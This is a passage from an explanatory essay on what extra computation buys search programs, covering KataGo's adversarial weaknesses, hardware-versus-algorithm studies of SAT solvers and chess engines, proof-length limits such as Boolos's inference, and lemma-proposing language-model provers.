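| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
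| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on newer attacks | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer network | Not reported | 78% at 65,536 |

Longer searches helped every defender tested at two lengths. Their win rates imply gains of about 100 to 230 Elo points for each tenfold increase in search, though some of those rates come from only 40 or 50 games. But the defenders started remarkably far behind an opponent that any competent amateur can beat. A little understanding of rings would have helped them more than thousands of times as much search.

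*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mixes both designs. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, the network cut the attacker's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. But these games don't test the network against an attacker trained to beat it, and every repair that Tseng and colleagues tested seemed to work until they trained a new attacker.

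Search easily fixes some weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues found another attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that the consequences of this mistake become clear within two or three moves, so a modest search finds it. Rings are harder because their consequences come much later, they vary enormously in form, and they rarely appear when KataGo plays itself. KataGo's network therefore has little to learn from, and the search depends on that network to select which moves to examine.

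### From games to proofs

A Hex program on a 9×9 board can't improve once it plays perfectly, but theorem proving has no such ceiling because there are always harder theorems to prove. A prover can hit a similar, artificial ceiling on a benchmark once it has solved nearly all the problems. If its results flatten before then, the cause must be the prover itself or how difficulty is spread among the theorems.

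The plateau in search with a fixed network probably carries over to theorem proving, since it comes from bad guidance and not from the rules of a game. Blind spots probably carry over too, in a milder form. Lean won't accept a false proof, so a blind spot only makes the prover miss proofs that exist. No opponent steers the prover towards theorems in its blind spots, but mathematicians may do so unintentionally when they pick open problems, since a problem often stays open because the familiar methods fail on it.

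The smooth progress seen in games carries over to theorem proving only as an average over many theorems. In Jones's lottery, a player with ten times as many draws always has a 91 per cent chance of beating its old version. A prover has to reach a fixed target rather than beat an opponent, so if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a certain theorem, ten thousand attempts will almost certainly fail and ten million will almost certainly produce a proof. This can happen even if the total number of theorems proved, across a wide range of difficulty, rises gently.

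A bigger difference is that playing a game well doesn't require proving anything. KataGo is superhuman on a board with 361 points. According to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), programs that prove the result of perfect play had by 2009 solved the 5×5 board and most rectangles of up to 30 points. To prove that a player can force a win, a program has to deal with every possible reply, including those a good player would dismiss at a glance. The large SAT proofs likewise have to rule out every colouring. Searching for a proof of an ordinary theorem is often easier, because one successful line of argument is enough. A prover with good intuition can therefore benefit from it much as a Go program does, unless the proof splits into an enormous number of cases.

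## Whether past gains came from faster machines or better methods

Giving one program more time measures how much extra computation helps a single method. Over several decades, though, both the machines and the methods changed, and people disagree about which produced the gains. Those who expect leaps tend to credit hardware, while those who expect a ceiling tend to credit new ideas. One way to separate the two effects is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

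### SAT solvers from two eras

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared two teams of solvers. One team had three solvers from 1996 to 2003, running on a 2019 computer. The other had three solvers from 2016 to 2019, running on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The experimenters also ran every solver on a computer from roughly its own period, so the results cover all four combinations of old and new solvers with old and new computers.

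| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 | 118 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved slightly more formulas on average (94) than the old solvers on the new machine (80). Both teams solved 124 formulas if we count every formula that at least one member solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had been at least as important as better hardware.

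The table also shows a statistical interaction, meaning that the gains from faster hardware and from a newer solver depended on each other. Two decades of hardware progress let Grasp solve 3 more formulas and MapleSat 118 more. MapleSat, which was 23 years newer, solved only 4 more formulas than Grasp on the 1999 machine but 119 more on the 2019 machine.

The gain from faster hardware depends on which solvers run on it, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Old solvers on the old machine solved 53 formulas on average, and new solvers on the new machine solved 191, a gain of 138. If we upgrade the machine first, hardware adds 27 formulas and the new solvers add the other 111. If we upgrade the solvers first, they add 41 and hardware adds 97. Hardware's share of the gain is therefore either 20 or 70 per cent, depending on the order.

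Grasp's apparent plateau is poor evidence about other programs of the same period. Grasp solved almost no additional formulas on the new processor, which had a clock about six times as fast and also did more work per tick. But siege, which was also unchanged, solved two and a half times as many formulas on the new processor as on the old one.

Fichte and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other formulas or solvers, since nobody has a good theory of why solvers do well in practice. Their tests hid some advantages of new hardware by using single-core solvers, capping memory at what a computer of about 2002 would have had, and leaving out recent formulas too large for the old machine. But the formulas came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers of later solvers may have tuned their programs on them, which would favour new methods. Given these choices, the slight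 win for new methods is too small to be reliable. The interaction between methods and hardware is large, though, and may be underestimated because the new solvers on the new machine had few formulas left to solve.

### How clause learning uses speed

Part of the interaction comes from clause learning, the technique of adding a new clause after each contradiction. Suppose a formula contains three rules about true-or-false variables:

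- if p and r are true, then s is true;
- if r and s are true, then t is true;
- p, s and t cannot all be true.

A solver guesses that p is true, then guesses values for 20 unrelated variables, then guesses that r is true. The first two rules force s and t to be true, which violates the third. A solver without clause learning changes r to false and continues. But whenever it changes one of the 20 unrelated guesses, it guesses that r is true again and reaches the same contradiction. This can happen about a million times, once for each combination of the 20 values.

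A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction to p and r and adds the clause "p is false or r is false". It then jumps back over the 20 unrelated guesses. From then on, whenever it guesses that p is true, it immediately sets r to false.

A solver that learns clauses finds more of them in 900 seconds on a faster machine, and each one can shorten the rest of the search. In the formula d = log N / log b, where d is the search depth, N is the number of nodes explored and b is the branching factor, a faster machine raises N for any solver and can also lower b during the run if the solver learns clauses.

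However, learned clauses fill up memory, and the solver has to keep checking whether they force any values, so keeping too many slows it down. The *Handbook of Satisfiability* lists several other techniques that a leading solver needs, including rules for deleting learned clauses and "lazy" data structures. The solver Chaff introduced the best-known of these structures in 2001. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its alternatives are false, so Chaff watches just two alternatives in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. This makes a large store of clauses much faster to check. A developer who expects a fast machine with plenty of memory can design a solver to learn and keep many clauses, but the same design may run poorly on a slow machine.

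Clause learning alone isn't enough for a solver to gain much from a faster machine, because Grasp had it too and gained little. According to *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), solvers of Grasp's time chose each guess by trying to satisfy as many clauses as possible, which took a lot of computation at every step. That would slow Grasp down on any machine, though, so it doesn't explain the small gain.

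Donald Knuth's solvers allow a cleaner comparison, because he wrote several generations of the technology in the same style and without special hardware tricks. Fichte and colleagues ran them on the same formulas. Knuth's solver without clause learning solved 6 formulas on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning solver solved 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. The solver without clause learning also benefited from the faster machine when a preprocessor simplified the formulas first, going from 4 solved to 45.

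The extra memory of modern machines can't explain these results, since the limit was 512 megabytes on both the old and modern machines. Raising it to a gigabyte for some solvers made little difference. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for why MapleSat, which won a major competition in 2019, did worse on the old machine than the older Glucose. They suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

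To compare methods over a longer period, Biere and colleagues collected winning solvers from 1992 to 2022, repaired the old code and ran everything on the same 2016 hardware. The newer solvers generally solved more problems on all six sets of test formulas. Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching, and another from several techniques introduced between about 2016 and 2020.

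These jumps can't be due to faster machines, because the machine never changed. But Biere and colleagues measured them on a modern computer, and the 2020 experiment found that new methods help most on modern computers. The same ideas might have produced much smaller jumps in 1999. Biere and colleagues also acknowledge that they help run the competitions or take part in them, and that developers tune each new solver on problems from earlier competitions. They included formulas from 2002 and 2011 to reduce this bias.

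### What regressions on chess and Go can measure

Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso took a statistical approach in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs from 1990 onwards. For each game they fitted a straight line,

rating = a + c × log₁₀(computing power),

so that c is the gain from ten times as much computing power.

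| Game | Programs | Elo gained per tenfold increase | Standard error | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 | 16 | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 | 24 | 49% |

Similar regressions for weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration explained between 73 and 94 per cent of the variation, although the one for protein folding used only five data points. Thompson and colleagues concluded that computing power accounts for half or more of the improvement in most of these fields. They also emphasised that steady gains required exponential increases in computing power. Chess programs used 38 per cent more of it each year on average, which amounts to a tenfold increase about every seven years.

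The regressions can't separate hardware from methods, because computing power is their only explanatory variable. Suppose that better methods add 30 Elo points a year and faster machines add 10. If computing power grows by 38 per cent a year, the regression attributes all 40 points to it and gives a gain of about 286 points per tenfold increase, when the true figure is about 71. The regression would still fit the data very well, because methods, computing power and ratings all rise together.

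Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they write that their figure for computing power "implicitly" includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. They defend the causal claim with evidence from outside the regression. Weather forecasters, for example, test whether a longer calculation improves the forecast before they ask for a faster computer, and organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show how much of the 242 points a faster machine would have added by itself.

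Tests with a fixed program suggest that new methods were essential to the straight line. Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3 gained less from each successive doubling of their thinking time, whereas the line across programs rises by 242 points per tenfold increase, or a constant 73 per doubling. That line probably stayed straight because developers kept replacing programs with ones that could use the newer machines.

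### Christiano's question

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to separate the gains from better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed two matches between an old program and a new one.

1. The old program runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter finds how little computation the new program needs to beat it. This measures how much the software has improved at the task for which the old program's developers designed it.
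2. The new program runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter finds how much computation the old program needs to compete. This measures the same improvement plus the adaptation to bigger computers.

In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program needs 1 per cent of the old hardware in the first match, which would make the software 100 times as efficient at the old level of play. The old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware in the second match, which would make the new software 10,000 times as efficient at the new level. The factor of 100 between these gains would be adaptation. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment.

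Hippke, who ran the Stockfish ladder, tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He used Rebel 6 because early versions of the obvious choice, Fritz, a leading program of 1997, couldn't communicate with modern testing software. He ran Rebel against Stockfish overnight on a modern computer, and it lost all 1,000 games. That implies a gap of at least roughly 1,000 Elo points, but it doesn't show how much more computation Rebel would have needed to match Stockfish.

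Hippke then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021, which were close enough in strength for the gap to be measured. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. Good desktop processors had become only about 8 times as fast in those years, so faster hardware alone couldn't have closed the gap. Eight times as much computation raised the older version's rating by 189 points. The full gap was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so Hippke concluded that computing power explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress.

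That range is probably too high. If the Stockfish team ran both versions on the same hardware, as is normal in such tests, the 631 points measure only the improvement in software. The 189 points from hardware should then be added to the 631, which makes hardware's share 23 per cent of the total. Hippke also tested only games of 30 seconds or less, so hardware's share could be different with normal thinking times.

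### Why the split can't be clean

Gains from neural networks are hard to attribute to either faster machines or better methods. In the discussion under Christiano's question, a commenter pointed out that KataGo, running on a single processor core and looking at one line of play per move, reaches a level that old Go programs couldn't reach on large clusters. The commenter still credited hardware for most of the gain, because the search techniques were old and fast machines had made it practical to train the networks. Hippke added that a chess program with a neural network gained slightly more from extra computation than traditional programs did, but performed worse than they did when computation was very limited.

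A factorial experiment tests two methods on two machines in every combination, so it can show whether the faster machine helps one method more than the other. But developers of the new method probably tested thousands of variants on modern computers. When an experimenter runs the resulting method on a 1999 machine, the gains from that earlier computation count as better software. For this reason Christiano wanted to exclude, or at least measure, endgame tables and other knowledge that programs had acquired with large computers.

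Such an experiment also can't show what people would have invented if computers had stopped improving in 1999. Developers might have spent the next 20 years looking for methods suited to slow machines, and those programs don't exist to be tested. Christiano would have liked a dedicated team to keep working on tiny computers. Fichte and colleagues worried that an open contest would distort the comparison by leading developers to optimise new solvers for old hardware. Both views make sense, because Christiano wanted to know the best possible software for a small machine, while Fichte and colleagues wanted to know how well existing software runs on one.

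### How far progress in language models depends on scale

The same problem affects language models, which guide the newest theorem provers. Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much less computation a new method needs for the same result. By an earlier estimate, methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain by training small models with and without particular innovations.

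Most of the innovations tested made little difference. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text in sequence, with the transformer. This gain grew with the amount of computation used in training. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, an early transformer's advantage was 352-fold. A second innovation, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, also mattered more at larger scale.

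Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain, measured at the computing budgets of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the two innovations whose benefits depend on scale. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for a 2026 conference put the total at 6,930-fold and the share at close to 90 per cent, so the details of the analysis affect the total much more than the share. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes a comparison from another version, covering 2017 to 2025. The gain was 21,400-fold with the historical growth in computation, but only 155-fold with computation held at a low level.

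Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives an example of how such a dependence arises. Multi-query attention is a technique that reduces a model's memory use. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mostly on small models that weren't short of memory, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important once models grew.

The main weakness of the 88 per cent estimate is the extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments were so small that their results have to be extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, but Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data.

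A figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) supports this objection. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't account for any of that, and its level is a modest target by today's standards. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise found that the computation needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. At the frontier, however, it found that progress came mainly from using nearly 5,000 times more training computation, while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient. There is good evidence that some major innovations depend on scale, but 88 per cent is probably too high for progress as a whole because it leaves out most of the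 contribution of data.

The choice of baseline can also change the answer. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same further improvement, which halves the computation needed at every size. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but is always exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Christiano's two matches can give different results for the same reason, since one measures progress at the old level of play and the other at the new level.

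If the benefit of a method depends on scale, extra computation can also help people discover it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a researcher who tries a new idea on a small model may see little benefit and give up on it. The same could happen in theorem proving. A developer with only the 1999 computer would have had little reason to prefer MapleSat's methods to Grasp's. Forecasts therefore leave out part of how more computation has led to progress if they hold the method fixed, or if they attribute gains to computation alone and ignore the people who redesigned the programs to use it.

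## Whether search can find the lemmas that shorten proofs

Clause learning and similar improvements help a solver find a proof sooner, but they don't change what a proof can contain. That limit is the main obstacle for some theorems, because every proof the solver can write is too long, and a short one needs a lemma or definition that appears nowhere in the statement. Mathematicians would call that lemma or definition the idea of the proof, and people disagree about whether search can find it or a person has to supply it.

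### The pigeonhole principle

If n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, at least two of them share a hole. To encode this principle for a SAT solver, a user creates one variable for each pigeon-hole pair. The variable is true if that pigeon sits in that hole. Some clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and others forbid two pigeons from sharing one. No assignment satisfies all the clauses, and the solver has to prove this.

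Clause-learning solvers write their proofs by resolution, a rule that combines "A or x" and "B or not x" into "A or B". Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Even a solver that never took a wrong step would have to write out the whole proof, so better guidance can't avoid this growth. In the formula d = log N / log b, guidance can bring b close to 1, but d is exponentially large here. A thousandfold speed-up therefore lets the solver handle only a limited number of extra pigeons, however many it could handle before.

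Extended resolution adds one rule, which lets a proof introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. Stephen Cook used it to write proofs that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit in n holes without sharing, and the size of these proofs grows only as n⁴. Each step removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon left. The new variables describe the resulting arrangement of n pigeons in n − 1 holes, in which two pigeons share a hole only if two shared one before. Repeating the step eventually puts two pigeons in one hole, which contradicts the assumption that none share. At this rate of growth, a program that can write proofs a thousand times as long can handle more than five times as many pigeons.

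Programs run into Haken's limit in practice. In *Some more curious inferences*, Ketland (2005) reported that a prover on his desktop computer took 21 minutes to prove the pigeonhole principle for n = 7. People find the same reasoning obvious, for example when a speaker has 15 handouts for 20 listeners and some must go without. In *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021), the running time of Kissat, a leading SAT solver, still grew exponentially with the number of pigeons. The paper's new solver did better with a suitable encoding, but its developers found no way to avoid exponential growth with another encoding.

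Another change of method removes almost all of the difficulty by using the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable, as are the holes. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability II* (2011) describes a form of resolution with such symmetries built in, so that a fact about one pigeon counts as a fact about all of them. The pigeonhole principle then has a proof of polynomial size, and a solver that follows one simple rule finds such a proof whatever other choices it makes. So a stronger proof system can also be easier to search, although this one helps only with problems that have the right symmetry.

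### How much lemmas can save

Proof theorists call the use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that anything provable in first-order logic with cuts is also provable without them. Aryal (2026) explains in *Studying proof data with proof theory* that every formula in a cut-free proof is a part of the theorem or its assumptions, apart from the terms substituted for variables. This helps a search, because the statement to be proved limits what can appear in the proof.

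*Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) gives an example of how much longer a proof can be without lemmas. Suppose that 0 has some property, and that if x has it, so does x + 1. A cut-free proof, which uses no lemmas, must apply the second assumption 1,024 times to show that 1,024 has the property. A proof with lemmas can first show that the property passes from any x to x + 2. Using this lemma twice shows that it passes from x to x + 4, and so on. Ten lemmas are enough to reach 1,024, and twenty to pass a million. A cut-free prover would need a machine about a thousand times faster to match the gain from ten more lemmas.

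*Making proofs without Modus Ponens* notes that removing lemmas can make a proof exponentially longer for statements built only from "and", "or" and "not". Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed in the late 1970s that the increase can be far larger in full first-order logic. They constructed sequences of theorems with fairly short proofs that use lemmas, but the shortest proofs without lemmas (called cut-free proofs) outgrow every tower of exponentials of fixed height. A tower of just five twos, 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), has 19,729 digits, and no computer could write a proof with that many steps. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) uses Orevkov's sequence to compare newer proof systems.

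These theorems are artificial, so the results don't measure how much lemmas shorten a typical proof. But they show that a cut-free prover can't always make up for its lack of lemmas with more computation.

### Boolos's curious inference

George Boolos published an example in 1987 that is even harder to shorten. It has five premises about an object 1, a successor function s, a function f and a property D:

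- f(n, 1) = s(1)
- f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))
- f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
- D(1)
- if D(x), then D(s(x))

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 is short for s(s(s(s(1)))).

On the whole numbers, the first three premises make f grow extremely fast: f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. This makes f(4, 4) a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger still. The direct proof starts from D(1) and applies the last premise repeatedly until it reaches D(f(5, 5)), which would take more steps than there are atoms in the universe. First-order lemmas shorten the proof, but according to Ketland, Boolos estimated that any proof in a standard first-order system would still contain at least f(4, 4) symbols.

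The short proof uses second-order logic, in which a formula can refer to all properties at once. Call a property inductive if 1 has it and s(x) has it whenever x does. Call an object a number if it has every inductive property. A short argument by induction shows that f(x, y) is a number whenever x and y are. Since 5 is a number, so is f(5, 5). The last two premises make D inductive, so every number has D, including f(5, 5). Ketland says the complete proof fills less than one page.

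Both proofs have the same premises and conclusion, so the ceiling comes from the system in which the prover has to write its proof. A first-order prover that also had the axioms of set theory could write a similar short proof using sets instead of properties, so the ceiling doesn't apply to first-order logic in general. Boolos also concluded that no standard first-order system is a good model of how people recognise logical consequences, because we quickly see that the inference is valid.

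### Higher-order provers on Boolos's problem

Higher-order provers can write the short proof because their logic allows statements about properties. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) tested five of them with a 300-second limit, and none solved the problem unaided. The researchers then added definitions of "inductive" and of a relation p, where p(x, y) means that f(x, y) has every inductive property.

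| Help | E | Zipperposition | Leo-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No proof | No proof | No proof |
| Two definitions | 13.8 seconds | 85.7 seconds | 231 seconds |
| One combined definition | 0.3 seconds | No proof | No proof |

The provers still had to find the lemmas. E proved that D is inductive. It also proved that if "f(x, y) is a number" is an inductive property of y for some x, the same is true for the next x. Starting from x = 1, it could use this second lemma four times to reach x = 5. Its proof took 45 inferences.

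Benzmüller and colleagues described the help as "suitable shorthand notations" and argued that a program could produce them by a general rule. When a problem defines a function by recursion, the program would define the inductive properties and then a relation stating that the function's values have all of them. Their account is plausible but understates the help, because p applies the right notion to the right function and so contains most of Boolos's idea. They also thought that full automation was within reach, but four years later Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, still had to supply one definition by hand. They explain that today's provers are built around cut-free search and generally don't introduce the definitions that a short proof needs. Higher-order provers can guess parts of some formulas, but this is usually far too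 weak.

These failures are weaker evidence than Haken's theorem, because a longer run might find the definition. A rough calculation suggests that blind search would need about 250,000 years on one processor to try every meaningful string of the definition's length, or 250 years on a machine a thousand times faster. Written compactly, the combined definition has 18 symbols, chosen from about a dozen, and there are about 2.7 × 10^19 strings of that length. The calculation assumes that one in a million of them makes sense and that E spends 0.3 seconds on each of those.

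### Why permitting lemmas isn't enough

A lemma can be any formula, so a prover that may use lemmas needs fewer steps but has far more options at each one. Without good guidance, it can easily perform worse than a prover without lemmas. SAT solvers have the same problem with extended resolution, which gives short proofs of the pigeonhole principle and many other facts. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) reported that there were no known implementations because "virtually nothing is known" about how to choose new variables that shorten a proof. *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (2017) still reported only limited success with extended resolution in practical solvers.

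Lemmas do make search much easier in one respect, because the prover can check each one separately. A prover that guesses each step of a 40-step proof correctly half the time needs about 10^12 attempts if it can test only complete proofs. If it can check every step separately, it needs about two tries per step, or 80 in all. Checking at just a few points in the proof gives most of this gain.

| Steps between checks | Average number of tries |
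|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 2.1 million |
| 10 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 256 |
| 1 | 80 |

The figures in the table apply when the prover already has the right intermediate statements, and finding those may be the hardest part. But guessing them can save computation even if most guesses are wrong. Suppose the prover has to guess the statement halfway through the proof, and spends 2.1 million tries on each candidate. This takes less search than looking for the whole proof directly, which takes a trillion tries, as long as more than about one candidate in 500,000 is right. If one in a thousand is right, the whole search takes about 2 billion tries. A language model trained on a lot of mathematics can plausibly guess that well on many problems, whereas blind enumeration of formulas usually can't.

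### Provers that propose lemmas

ByteDance's Seed-Prover (*Seed-Prover*, 2025) writes lemmas before it attempts the main theorem. On the hardest problems, it works in four stages.

1. A language model proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, without committing itself to any approach. If the problem asks for all functions that satisfy some equation, it might conjecture that such a function never takes the same value twice, or that it is periodic.
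2. The prover tries to prove or disprove each conjecture. It makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages.
3. Proved conjectures go into a pool of lemmas, which the model uses to propose more conjectures. After a few days the pool contains several thousand facts.
4. The program ranks the lemmas and uses a few hundred of the best to attempt the main theorem. Lemmas that the prover rarely managed to prove get a high rank, because they often turn out to be crucial.

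If every conjecture used all its allowed attempts, the first 5,000 would take between 320,000 and 1.28 million attempts. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Seed-Prover and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. Three of the five needed the pool of conjectures. Seed-Prover also proved 121 of 155 problems from earlier Olympiads. Its developers didn't report what the same computation would have achieved without lemmas, so although the approach works, we can't tell how much the lemmas contributed.

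*HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison. Its system, Hilbert, combines a general language model, the reasoner, with a smaller model that specialises in Lean proofs. The specialist first tries to prove the theorem, with four attempts. If it fails, the reasoner looks for relevant theorems in Lean's library, writes an ordinary proof and turns it into a Lean outline with gaps. Lean checks that the theorem would follow if every gap were filled. The specialist then makes four attempts to fill each gap. If it fails, the reasoner checks that the gap's statement is correct and attempts a short proof itself. Hilbert splits any remaining gap in the same way, up to five levels deep.

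Lean checks the outline first, so Hilbert doesn't spend time proving lemmas that wouldn't be enough to prove the theorem. Hilbert solved more miniF2F problems than plain sampling from either model did.

| System | Budget per problem | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 16,384 attempts | 49.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B alone | 8,192 attempts | 92.2% |
| Hilbert with both models | At most 11,300 model calls | 99.2% |

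Hilbert averaged only 939 calls on the problems it had to split. Calls and attempts don't all use the same amount of computation, so the table isn't an exact comparison. Still, the specialist solved about 75 per cent of the problems with its first four attempts, and two levels of splitting raised that to 98 per cent.

On PutnamBench, Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker reasoner, gpt-oss-120b, Hilbert solved only 88. The specialist alone, repeatedly correcting its own errors, had solved 86 of 644. So splitting a problem into lemmas gained almost nothing on this set unless a good model chose the lemmas. This is consistent with search being limited by its guidance, which here has to supply useful lemmas as well as the steps between them.

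### Inventing lemmas or recombining known ones

Both provers seem mostly to recombine known ideas. Seed-Prover's conjectures about functions are the standard ones an experienced contestant would try, and Hilbert starts by searching the library. Seed-Prover's results are consistent with this. It solved 72 of 85 past Olympiad problems in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics, where solutions more often depend on a construction specific to the problem. Fourteen problems are too few to be sure, though, and Seed-Prover may also have done worse because combinatorics can be awkward to express in Lean.

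Aryal looked for signs of good lemmas in a much larger collection. He compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and compared them with mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people wrote and reviewed. Intermediate claims make 40 per cent of the proofs in OpenAI's library longer, compared with 13 per cent in mathlib. Aryal also estimated how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved once and reused. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible reduction in length, and mathlib's achieved 73 per cent. Among proofs that don't call Lean's automatic tactics, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent.

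So the machine proofs contain many intermediate claims that contribute little. Part of the difference is probably because mathlib's reviewers expect tidy proofs. The measurements are also a poor guide to originality, because a proof with one original lemma and many useless ones would score badly.

Programs can also extract lemmas from proofs they have already found. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* describes a method that finds repetition in a long cut-free proof and adds lemmas to shorten it. This can't solve Boolos's problem directly, because the cut-free proof is too long to write out. But a program could apply the method to small cases, generalise the resulting lemmas and try them on larger cases. In the example with 1,024, the lemma that takes x to x + 4 is useful for reaching 16.

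Definitions are harder to search for than lemmas. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but a definition is neither true nor false, so a prover can judge it only by what it helps to prove. That feedback may come much later, though in Boolos's problem it comes quickly, because the right definition leads to a proof in under a second.

The distinction between inventing and recombining also matters less than it seems. The main notion in Boolos's short proof, having every inductive property, goes back to Gottlob Frege and Richard Dedekind in the nineteenth century. By a strict standard, Boolos recombined existing ideas when he applied this notion to a particular function, and that was enough to replace a proof too long to fit in the universe with one that fits on a page.

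## What extra inference compute buys language-model provers

A language-model prover samples its lemmas and proofs, so it can fail 999 times on a problem and succeed on the thousandth attempt. If the trained model stays the same, the benefit of more attempts depends on each attempt's chance of success, which varies enormously from problem to problem.

### The mathematics of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p. Then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The prover's expected pass@k score is the average of this probability over all the problems in a test.

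On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a prover's chance of success per attempt is 50 per cent for each of the first 50 problems, 1 per cent for the next 30, one in 100,000 for the next 10 and zero for the last 10.

| Attempts per problem | Expected number of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3 |
| 100 | 69.0 |
| 1,000 | 80.1 |
| 10,000 | 81.0 |
| 100,000 | 86.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 90.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 90.0 |

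Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 adds less than one solved problem, but the next tenfold increase adds more than five, and the one after that nearly four. Progress flattens around 81 problems because of a gap in difficulty between two groups of problems, and a developer who stopped at 10,000 attempts would probably conclude that the prover had reached its ceiling. The actual ceiling is 90, because no number of attempts can solve a problem with p = 0. The developer can't easily tell the two plateaus apart, since at both of them the remaining problems have had few successes or none.

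Published tests usually stop far too early to settle whether search hits a ceiling. If a prover has failed 64 times on a problem, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below 4.6 per cent.

With many problems of varied difficulty, the steps blur into a smooth curve whose shape depends on how p is distributed. If there are as many problems with p between 1/100 and 1/1,000 as between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, and so on, the score grows logarithmically, as it did for theorems spread evenly over proof lengths. If instead the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(a−1), the curve follows a power law, and the share still unsolved after a large number k of attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−a). With a = 1/2, a hundred times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues derived this connection for language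 models in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Such a curve can arise even if the prover learns nothing between attempts. How far it continues depends on problems whose p is still too small to measure.

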